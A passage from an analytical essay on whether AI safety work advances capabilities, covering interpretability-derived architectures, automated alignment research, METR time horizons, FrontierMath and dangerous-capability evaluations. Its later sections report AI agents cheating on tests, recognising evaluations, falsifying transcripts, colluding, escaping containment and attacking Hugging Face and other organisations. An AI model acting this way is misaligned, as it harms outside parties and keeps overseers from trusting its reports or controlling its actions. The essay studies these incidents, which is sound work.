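| H3 (the new design) | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older state-space models were bad at remembering what came after a particular event and at comparing words from different places in a text. They designed H3 to do both:

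Output = Q × Diagonal(Shift(K) × V)

Here Q, K and V are three versions of the input, and "Shift" and "Diagonal" are two simple state-space models. Suppose a text contains "a 3" and, much later, another "a":

1. The shift part keeps the last few words, so "a" is still available when the model reaches "3".
2. Multiplying by V lets the "3" through, because the word before it was "a".
3. The diagonal part stores the "3" for the rest of the text.
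4. Multiplying by Q releases the "3" when "a" comes round again.

Interpretability deserves some of the credit for this, but it is hard to tell how much. Associative recall comes from a 2016 paper, and H3's overall form comes from an earlier technique called linear attention. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) credits H3 with closing most of the gap between state-space models and attention for the first time. The H3 paper also introduced FlashConv, an algorithm that makes better use of graphics chips and is not based on the work on induction heads. The survey traces later software for running state-space models efficiently back to FlashConv.

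H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces also nearly disappears in the version that Fu and colleagues scaled up, a hybrid that keeps two ordinary attention layers. On its own, H3 had a perplexity 3.0 points lower than Gated State Spaces. When both designs had two attention layers, the difference was only 0.2 points (19.6 against 19.8), and both beat the transformer. At that size, a designer who didn't know about induction heads could have got most of the benefit by adding two attention layers to an existing model.

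*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3 and relied more openly on interpretability. It added harder versions of the recall task and other tasks such as counting and arithmetic, and used them to choose between designs. The designs ranked in the same order on these tasks as on ordinary text, so researchers could reject a bad idea after a test that took little compute. This method of testing may be the most useful thing capabilities researchers took from the work on induction heads.

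With 355 million parameters, Hyena almost matched a transformer (a perplexity of 9.2 against 9.1) and took 18% less computation to train, which Poli and colleagues round to 20%. The saving was under 1% in the smaller pair of models they compared. They did not test language models with more than a billion parameters.

If the 20% saving had held for the largest models, it would have equaled about two months of growth in training compute, assuming developers quadruple that compute every year (ln 1.25 ÷ ln 4 = 0.16 years). If a tenth of the credit belongs to interpretability, its share would be about six days. Even that may be too high, since many designs that work in small models lose their advantage in large ones. One participant in a later discussion of H3 thought this had happened to almost every attempt to build extra structure into neural networks.

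### Whether to publish

Some people in AI safety worried about H3 because they saw it as a capabilities gain that came from interpretability. This concern was one reason two safety researchers, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, wrote about whether to publish interpretability findings. They concluded in 2023 that no general rule would work, and that researchers should compare how easily a finding advances alignment with how easily it advances capabilities. They thought basic discoveries about neural networks can be risky because such discoveries often suggest new ways to improve a model.

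In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares reaffirmed his long-standing support for interpretability research, but wanted researchers to keep a finding private if it could significantly advance capabilities. He admitted that secrecy slows research down, and proposed a network across organisations whose members would share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

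One commenter replied to Hobbhahn and Chan that their argument was a reason for caution about advancing capabilities in general and had little to do with interpretability. Physicists once withheld some results on nuclear fission because they saw how those results might lead to a bomb. The commenter thought an interpretability researcher with an equally specific worry should do the same, but did not think the field as a whole was likely enough to improve capabilities to justify general secrecy. Another person expected interpretability to lead the industry towards models that people can understand. A sceptic answered that somebody could build an AGI from well-understood parts and still not understand the AGI itself.

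H3 is a weak argument for secrecy. Chan himself later wrote that the paper should not change anybody's opinion much in either direction. To prevent H3, Olsson and colleagues would have had to conceal which two simple tasks matter for language, though one had already been public for six years. Doing so would also have hidden induction heads from safety researchers outside Anthropic. Soares's proposal makes more sense for a discovery that few people could make and that leads directly to a better model.

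### Later uses of interpretability

People who only want better models also study how models work inside. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, long study of attention has led to many fundamental improvements. Its examples are attention sinks, which are words that absorb a lot of a model's attention regardless of their meaning, and outlier values, which are internal numbers far larger than the rest. Some of this work was informal analysis, unlike the detailed circuit tracing that safety researchers usually do. If it counts as interpretability, interpretability certainly improves capabilities, but developers had good commercial reasons to do that work themselves.

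A 2026 Anthropic experiment is a more recent example of interpretability in training. Claude used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes, to stop a small model from flattering users, then trained the model on the resulting answers. Anthropic reports that this gave cleaner training examples than prompting did. The purpose was to make the model more honest, but a less flattering model is also a better product. The same method could bring out other behaviour, including behaviour unrelated to safety.

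Interpretability could also help companies sell models, even if it doesn't make the models more capable. Amodei points out that the law requires explanations for some decisions, which keeps opaque models out of those markets. If researchers learn to explain a model's decisions, a lender might start to use it. That would be welcome if the explanations were accurate, but a plausible but wrong explanation could lead the lender to use an unreliable model.

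### The plan to automate alignment research

AI companies increasingly use AI to develop AI, and many safety researchers fear that human research on alignment will not keep up. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team, which has since collapsed, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". One of its leaders, Jan Leike, now runs alignment research at Anthropic. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that he doesn't think anyone is ready to align a system much smarter than people. He hopes to start with an easier problem: building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, thinks that without automating this research, people would be "left in the dust".

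Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a typical version of the plan:

1. Developers build AI agents that can run alignment experiments, and check that the agents are not secretly pursuing goals of their own.
2. These agents help to align the next generation of agents and to assess whether it is safe. That generation then does the same for its successors, and people do less of the research each time.
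3. Developers hand over the main responsibility for research when the agents are better than people at every part of it.

The agents have to read papers, write training code, run experiments and work out why they failed, much as any AI researcher does. Companies want these skills anyway. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of all its AI development to AI, and that its engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025.

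### Anthropic's experiments

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of Claude studied how a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one, as people may one day have to do with AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

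Their best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and less well on programming (0.47), but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models. Some copies cheated, including one that found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and had the strong model ignore its teacher and choose that answer.

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered far more of alignment. It tested agents on ten faults that researchers already know how to measure: sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, reward hacking, concealed uncertainty, giving in to jailbreaks, and following instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents based on Claude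 Opus 4.8 tried to reduce it by retraining a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and used the score to plan its next attempt. The agents continued for up to 48 hours.

The agents could not see the test questions or copy behaviour from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. On each benchmark they measured

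Share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

and combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises a method that neglects one of them. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%.

The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten faults. Their best method for each fault also improved the model on a benchmark they had not worked with. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger.

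Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human safety researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in the field and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours of searching. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

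This result is less decisive than it sounds. The human researchers could not test an idea and revise it, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about three points (one standard deviation), the highest score would still be about eight points too high. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas 20%, but the human figure is an average for six people. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues do not regard the study as a direct comparison, and suggest that people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine the results.

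In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours it found about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the score covered only the same ten faults. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

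### Mistakes that nobody notices

The August study is good evidence that AI can speed up alignment research when a reliable score exists. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are worried about the rest of alignment research, where people may be unable to tell whether an answer is right. A company cannot give a dangerous model real power to find out whether it misbehaves, so it has to run substitute tests and judge what they imply. People may misjudge what the tests imply and never find out.

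On this view, automated research could lead a company to release a misaligned system even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to sabotage anything. Training these AIs on human approval has the same drawback as RLHF, because it doesn't correct the mistakes that people miss. The AIs also make mistakes that a person would not look for. For example, one might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Current models are already unreliable when a task is too hard. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

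Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how developers combine the evidence. Suppose each of three safety tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. But if copies of the same AI designed all three, there might be a 5% chance that they share a flaw that makes them all miss it, and the overall chance would then be about 5%, or fifty times higher. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model probably share more.

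These problems affect capabilities research much less, because a developer can easily check whether a new model is better at programming. Anthropic agrees that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems. Automation may therefore help capabilities more than it helps alignment. Suppose dangerous AI and a solution to alignment are each ten years away at today's pace. If automation makes capabilities research five times faster and alignment research three times faster, dangerous AI arrives in two years and the solution in just over three.

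That is a good reason to fear automating AI research in general, but not to stop automating alignment research. If companies automate capabilities research anyway and leave alignment research to people, solving alignment will still take ten years. Automated alignment research does net harm if it leads a company or government to go ahead when it would otherwise have waited, or if trying to build better automated alignment researchers speeds up capabilities research even more.

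### Speeding up only what alignment needs

Some safety researchers hope to avoid the second danger by improving only the abilities that alignment needs. Greenblatt and Julian Stastny want AI to be able to take over safety research before it reaches more dangerous milestones. Such an AI would need to be broadly aligned, good at AI research, and good at messy conceptual questions that have no known answers to check against. They accept that some general acceleration might be unavoidable. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, suggests improving AI's strategic judgement so that it might recognise that rapid self-improvement is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. He warns that a misaligned AI could use the same judgement to take over.

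A critic of these proposals doubts that anyone can improve such abilities without also advancing AI capabilities. Poor judgement on messy problems holds back capabilities research as well as alignment research, and training in one kind of reasoning often helps with others, as when models trained on logic puzzles improved at unrelated mathematics. The critic also thinks the proposals address the wrong problem. Larger models may become good at conceptual research anyway, but developers still cannot reliably stop them from flattering users or breaking their own rules, and nobody should hand over alignment research to a system they cannot trust. Any acceleration of AI progress also leaves less time for work that AI cannot speed up, such as campaigning for a pause.

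Supporters sometimes reply that safety researchers are unlikely to improve on work that companies already spend billions of dollars on. This is hard to reconcile with the supporters' belief that the companies have overlooked an easy way to make AI better at conceptual research. The critic is not certain that the proposals would do harm, but would rather people worked on models' tendency to behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

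Researchers could help settle the matter by training a model to reason better about philosophy and measuring whether it also improves at AI research. This would be a version of Hendrycks and Mazeika's balance test. Until someone finds an ability that can be improved without also making the model better at AI research, the critic's position seems safer.

### How close each kind of work is to capabilities

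Several groups usually have to build on an interpretability finding before it makes AI more capable. Olsson and colleagues explained a circuit, other researchers turned the explanation into tests and then into a new layer, and a company would still have had to show that the layer worked in a very large model. The project could have failed at any of these steps. A tool that finds faults during training needs fewer steps, because the company that owns it can use it on its next model.

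The risk from automated alignment research depends on whether people use an existing model or train one to be a better researcher. Running an existing model on known alignment problems adds little to capabilities. Most of the methods in the August study involved training a small model on its own outputs to correct a particular fault, which would not help anyone build a more powerful model. But training a model to be a better researcher improves capabilities directly, even if its developers intend to use it only for alignment.

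The software that runs the agents is somewhere in between. Anthropic has published it so that others can align their models. A developer could replace the safety benchmarks with programming ones and have the same agents search for ways to make a model more capable. This would hardly help Anthropic, which already uses AI throughout its research, but it might save a smaller developer some months of work.

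## Evaluations of dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to show what a powerful model could do if someone misused it or it acted on its own, which helps people decide whether to release it, restrict it or stop training it. Testers give the model the tools an attacker would have and a hard task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and see whether it succeeds. They often switch off the safeguards that normally block harmful requests, because determined users or people who steal the model may find a way around them. If the model does well, the company can hold it back or add protections, and a government can warn likely victims.

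Critics say the tests can also do harm. Developers may aim for a published score or boast about it, and people may trust a model too much because it passed. In the summer of 2026, models attacked real organisations during testing.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model has an even chance of completing. METR calculates it in three steps:

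1. Skilled people do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity while METR times them.
2. AI agents attempt the same tasks, six times each.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agents' success to the length of the task.

In simplified form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 0.7, the model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 33% on an eight-hour task.

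METR's graph of these horizons is famous because it shows exponential growth. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople share it constantly, usually to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. A Google DeepMind engineer called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says people in the technology world eagerly await each update.

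The measurements don't support such strong conclusions. In a January note on the method's limits, one of its main authors at METR (2026) complained that people overstate its precision and misread its meaning. A four-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for four hours, or that anyone can safely delegate four-hour jobs to it. On tasks that require seeing and operating a computer screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but the 95% confidence interval ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

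One reason for the uncertainty is a shortage of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models' horizons were between one and four hours in 2025, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR now calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

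There is strong evidence that the graph attracts attention and that people read too much into it, but much weaker evidence that it has sped up AI. None of these accounts traces an investment to the graph, and *How to game the METR plot* shows that a developer could manipulate the results, but not that any developer has done so.

METR's January note explains how the time horizon measure could become a target. Developers can train a model on any task that a computer can mark, so they are always training on tasks like METR's. METR keeps many of its tasks private, which makes those hard to train on, but developers can write similar ones. They would probably do so anyway, because customers will pay for a model that can finish a long programming job. Making the time horizon a target therefore probably adds little to the commercial incentive developers already have.

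METR's graph is more useful as an advertisement, because it gives companies independent support for a claim they like to make. Tests of dangerous knowledge can have the same effect, since Ren and colleagues found that scores on them rise with general capability. But the people who most want AI to slow down also rely on METR's work. The AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The graph could lead investors to buy shares and politicians to regulate, and nobody has measured which happens more.

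A misleading graph could do harm in either case. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the famous extrapolations are wrong. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than METR's trend implies, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. He thinks part of the reason is that automatically marked tests favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones.

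METR has tried to correct this. In November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update included much longer and more open-ended tasks. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies are unlikely to advertise these results, but they are more informative about whether AI can take over research than another doubling of the time horizon on programming tasks would be.

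### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Although it measures mathematical ability rather than danger, it is a clear example of a developer having an undisclosed stake in a test of its own models. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with 2.0% for the best earlier model. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI used the result in its marketing. According to a forum post cited in the article, the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems did not know that OpenAI was involved.

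Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025) states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see all the problems and the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was keeping back for independent tests. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's funding. Epoch asked before it announced the benchmark in November 2024 and received permission only in time for the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems. Critics called the affair "manipulative and disgraceful", a phrase that became the headline of Meyer's article in Fortune (2025).

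Some people suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. Epoch's disclosure gives no evidence of this, and Epoch staff said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them.

A company that sees a test in advance can raise its score without training on the test, by trying several versions of a model and announcing the best result. Luck inflates such a result, and may have inflated the result for the best of the agents' methods in Anthropic's August study. But this could not explain o3's lead, because if the true success rate had been 2%, picking the best of 20 versions on 250 problems would have added less than two percentage points.

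The 50 secret solutions help check whether a model was trained on the answers. A model that had memorised the other 250 solutions should do better on those problems than on the 50. But the check is not very sensitive, because for a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the gap must be around 13 percentage points to be statistically significant.

FrontierMath gave OpenAI a private measure of progress in mathematics and a striking score to publish. OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write problems without Epoch, so Epoch probably did little to speed up progress. The secrecy did more damage, because it made OpenAI's claim about its own model look more independent than it was.

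### How much a passed test is worth

If a model completes a dangerous task and the testers have ruled out cheating, they know it has the ability. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have given it poor tools, or the model may have recognised the test and held back.

Suppose that 20% of new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of those and never fails a safe one. A model that passes has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models detect the test half the time, and always underperform when they do, the test catches only 40% of them, and a model that passes has a 13% chance of being dangerous. The test still gives useful information, because 13% is lower than 20%. But it does harm if the company releases a model because it believes the chance is 5%, and would have waited had it known the chance was 13%.

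Developers and evaluators already have trouble with models that recognise tests. GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo Research would not treat the model's low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence. OpenAI's published result shows that Astra can mislead its testers when told to evade the monitors, but not that it does so unprompted. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* goes further than this result, saying that Astra began to recognise when someone was watching and altered its explanations accordingly.

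Evaluators can read a model's reasoning for signs that it is failing on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to show that the results were not misleading. METR warned that this approach would need considerable work as models improved. The approach is less reliable with Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

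Records of what a model did can also be false. During the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents looked for ways to alter the transcripts of their own actions. METR's investigators found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they checked, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to get a pass mark from an automatic scorer, which is less alarming than plotting against their developers, but a false record still misleads its readers. The investigators had so much material that they relied on AI to analyse it. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, of the think tank GovAI, calling such tools "super, super unreliable".

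Cheating can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. The investigators understood that OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent got its answer, so agents could have received credit for attacks they never carried out.

Chan also objects that tests published before a release may not reflect how companies use their models. Companies run new models internally before they finish testing them, sometimes without the usual safeguards. A test of the public version, with its filters on, is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the version used inside the company.

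An accurate evaluation result can go out of date within months. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with realistic defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to break in, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Sol's failure was therefore no reassurance about the next generation of models. The typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

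AISI urged caution about the result because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, some standard protections were missing, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) added that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

### Tests that harmed outsiders

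In July 2026 OpenAI started a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Faults in the evaluation made some tasks impossible, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those assigned such tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents made contact with one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

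The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Some recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task and took part anyway. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing.

Other testers soon reported their own failures. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Gioino notes that the models ran without the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI's agents also acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 attempts at two cyber challenges, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). The actions were unsuccessful, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. AISI accepts that its test design was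 partly responsible. It informed GitHub, the software platform where some of the activity took place, and arranged for METR to review the incident.

The testing company Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers invented a company name for an exercise and did not notice that a real website used it. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a few, a model targeted the real site.

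Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three more events, in October, in which agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff during an outside company's alignment evaluation. The agents did not reach any private data, but the danger is evidently not confined to tests of hacking. In November, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) drew attention to a brief OpenAI report about a breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. The breach happened nearly a week after the attack on Hugging Face, during the same evaluations that had led to that attack.

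Several organisations stopped work because of these incidents. According to Hexnode, Irregular paused the evaluations involved and notified the people affected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, reports that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a two-week pause in the training that prepares models for release, and a delay to the company's largest planned training run until 28 August. After another escape in September, OpenAI paused training again. By December AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model than OpenAI's September release, which suggests that the second pause had ended too.

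### Were the incidents worth it?

Defenders of the tests answer that it is better to discover such behaviour in an evaluation than after a release. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at a security company, argues that the organisations involved found weaknesses in their containment before criminals could make wide use of similar techniques. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators agreed in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and added that it might be the last one people get.

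Suppose the incidents did $10 million of damage, and the same behaviour after a release would do $1 billion. The tests were then worthwhile if they had more than a 1% chance of preventing the later damage. Even a pessimist might think the chance was that high, because the incidents led companies to improve their safeguards and gave outside researchers more than a thousand transcripts to study.

But the calculation leaves out a better alternative: OpenAI could have tested its agents in tighter isolation and learned what they were capable of without exposing Hugging Face. The damage came from poor containment, so it should not count as a normal risk of an evaluation run with reasonable care. OpenAI's tests also did not reveal the attack. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report.

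It is also uncertain whether the same thing would have happened after a release. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, and the configurations it used are not on sale. It is unusual for agents to have their safeguards off and impossible tasks to complete. But users can remove the refusal training from any model whose weights they can download, and the NCSC expects such models to match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027. For those models, an evaluation without safeguards gives a realistic picture of what could happen after release.

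Zero Energy is a better example of what the tests can achieve. AISI reported no harm to outsiders, and the NCSC immediately used the result to warn organisations that any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It told them to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, keep tested backups, and disconnect from the internet any equipment they cannot monitor. Organisations that follow this advice will also be safer from human attackers, even if AISI's simulation was unrealistic.

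### When a company tests its own model

If safety research is work meant to reduce harm, whether a company's test of its own model counts depends on why the company runs it. A sales team might test whether a model can find flaws in software to attract customers, while a safety team might run the same test to decide who should have access. Most companies would measure their models' abilities even if they had no concern for safety, because they need to know what they are selling.

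A capability test has a protective purpose if the company has said in advance which score would make it delay a release or restrict a feature. If no score would change the release, the test is product research, regardless of which department ran it. By this standard, OpenAI's use of FrontierMath would count as product research unless some safety decision depended on the score, and Epoch's account of the arrangement mentions none.

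Companies have a conflict of interest when they evaluate their own models, even if their intentions are good. Max von Thun, of the Open Markets Institute, told Tom's Hardware that he believes many of the companies' worries about AI are sincere, but he does not want the companies to decide which risks are acceptable. Outsiders can at least repeat a company's measurements, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to let some outsiders work in their offices.

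METR did something like this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's figure is compatible with that estimate but more alarming. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

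Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Because Anthropic had published the threshold beforehand, outsiders could compare the report's measurement with the threshold and ask the company what it intended to do.

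## Does safety research lend legitimacy to AI companies?

A company can gain from safety research even if the research does nothing to its models. People who think a company is responsible may be readier to work for it, invest in it, buy from it and let it regulate itself. Some critics conclude that safety research does harm by improving the reputation of companies that governments ought to restrain. Their argument has four steps:

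1. A company does safety research, pays for it, or lets outsiders do it with the company's models.
2. The research makes the company look more responsible.
3. The better reputation brings in staff, investors and customers, so the company builds more powerful AI sooner.
4. It also persuades the public and politicians that somebody is dealing with the danger, so they press less hard for regulation or a halt.

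A good reputation could help a company raise money without making anyone in government less worried, or the reverse, so each effect needs its own evidence. How much either matters depends on what the research achieves. If a project makes AI much safer, that benefit may outweigh the harm of improving the company's image. But if the project achieves nothing and the company is doing harm, even a slightly better image makes the project net negative.

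### Who makes the charge

Liron Shapira, in *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble*, writes for people who think nobody will solve alignment in time. He compares current safety research to psychoanalysis because researchers put a model into invented situations, describe its "personality" and hope the description will hold for stronger models, which he expects it won't. The quirks of vacuum tubes affected what early computers did, but nobody predicts what a modern computer will do by studying the electricity in its transistors. Shapira thinks the quirks of today's Claude will be just as useless for predicting a mature superintelligence. He also argues that the research lets executives and policymakers feel they have dealt with safety.

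That directly hinders anyone who wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. But Shapira relies on an analogy and names no official who dropped a demand for regulation because of safety research.

Other critics care more about present harms and corporate power. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in a 2024 paper that people trying to build AGI use talk of safety and benefiting humanity to escape accountability for the damage their systems do. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, has warned that audits of AI systems can strengthen the companies' position and distract from structural remedies. Max von Thun told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American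 companies began asking for slower development just as Chinese models were undercutting them on price. Like von Thun, she accepts that the companies are also genuinely worried about safety.

Free-market critics fear the regulation that safety advocates might obtain. Matthew Petti argued in the libertarian magazine Reason in September 2026 that would-be regulators, including the leaders of AI companies, are pushing to leave the technology with an unaccountable monopoly. He thinks a ban on uncontrolled research would stop the public from understanding AI and building defences against its harmful uses. He quotes Torres, who calls the debate between AI companies and "doomers" a "narcissism of small differences".

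Shapira thinks safety work calms politicians who ought to act, while Petti thinks fears about AI safety drive them to act too harshly. Each could be right about some politicians, but the same study is unlikely to both reassure and frighten the same one. Petti objects mainly to the fears and to proposed laws, and would like more people to be able to do research on AI.

### The founding of three companies

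The best historical evidence for the charge is that people worried about AI helped start the leading AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky is a fierce opponent of OpenAI, which may have influenced Altman's account, but Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* similarly reports that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the risk of extinction to a wide audience, was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI.

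The connection is closest at Anthropic. According to Fortune, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI partly because they thought it put too much emphasis on commercial products and too little on safety. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, traces Amodei's concern to a 2013 debate with Yudkowsky and others, before Amodei worked in technology. In 2017 Amodei told an interviewer that he worked mainly on safety at OpenAI, on a two-person team with Paul Christiano. He already feared an arms race between companies, and he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would work with an international body. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

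Safety research had little to do with the founding of DeepMind or OpenAI. DeepMind was founded in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, before Amodei and his co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. The founders were motivated by the idea that AGI was possible and dangerous, which came from philosophy, online essays and conferences. Anthropic is different because some of its founders had become known for safety research and used that experience to build the company.

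It is harder to say what would have happened otherwise. By 2015 neural networks were succeeding at so many tasks that large companies had good reasons to invest in them even without Bostrom's warnings. If nobody had founded Anthropic, its seven founders would probably have kept working on AI elsewhere. Founding it mainly added a competitor, which could have sped up the race even if the new company behaved better than the others.

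Shaya Zarkesh, an early Anthropic employee, now thinks the company accelerated the race by advancing the most capable models itself and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google (*A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, 2026). By his account, Anthropic at first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the leaders without speeding them up, and eventually came to favor pushing towards AI that improves itself. He also thinks its hostile view of its competitors and of China has made cooperation harder. Yet he calls its alignment research valuable. So a person can think Anthropic has done more harm than good without thinking the same of its alignment research.

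### Staff, customers and investors

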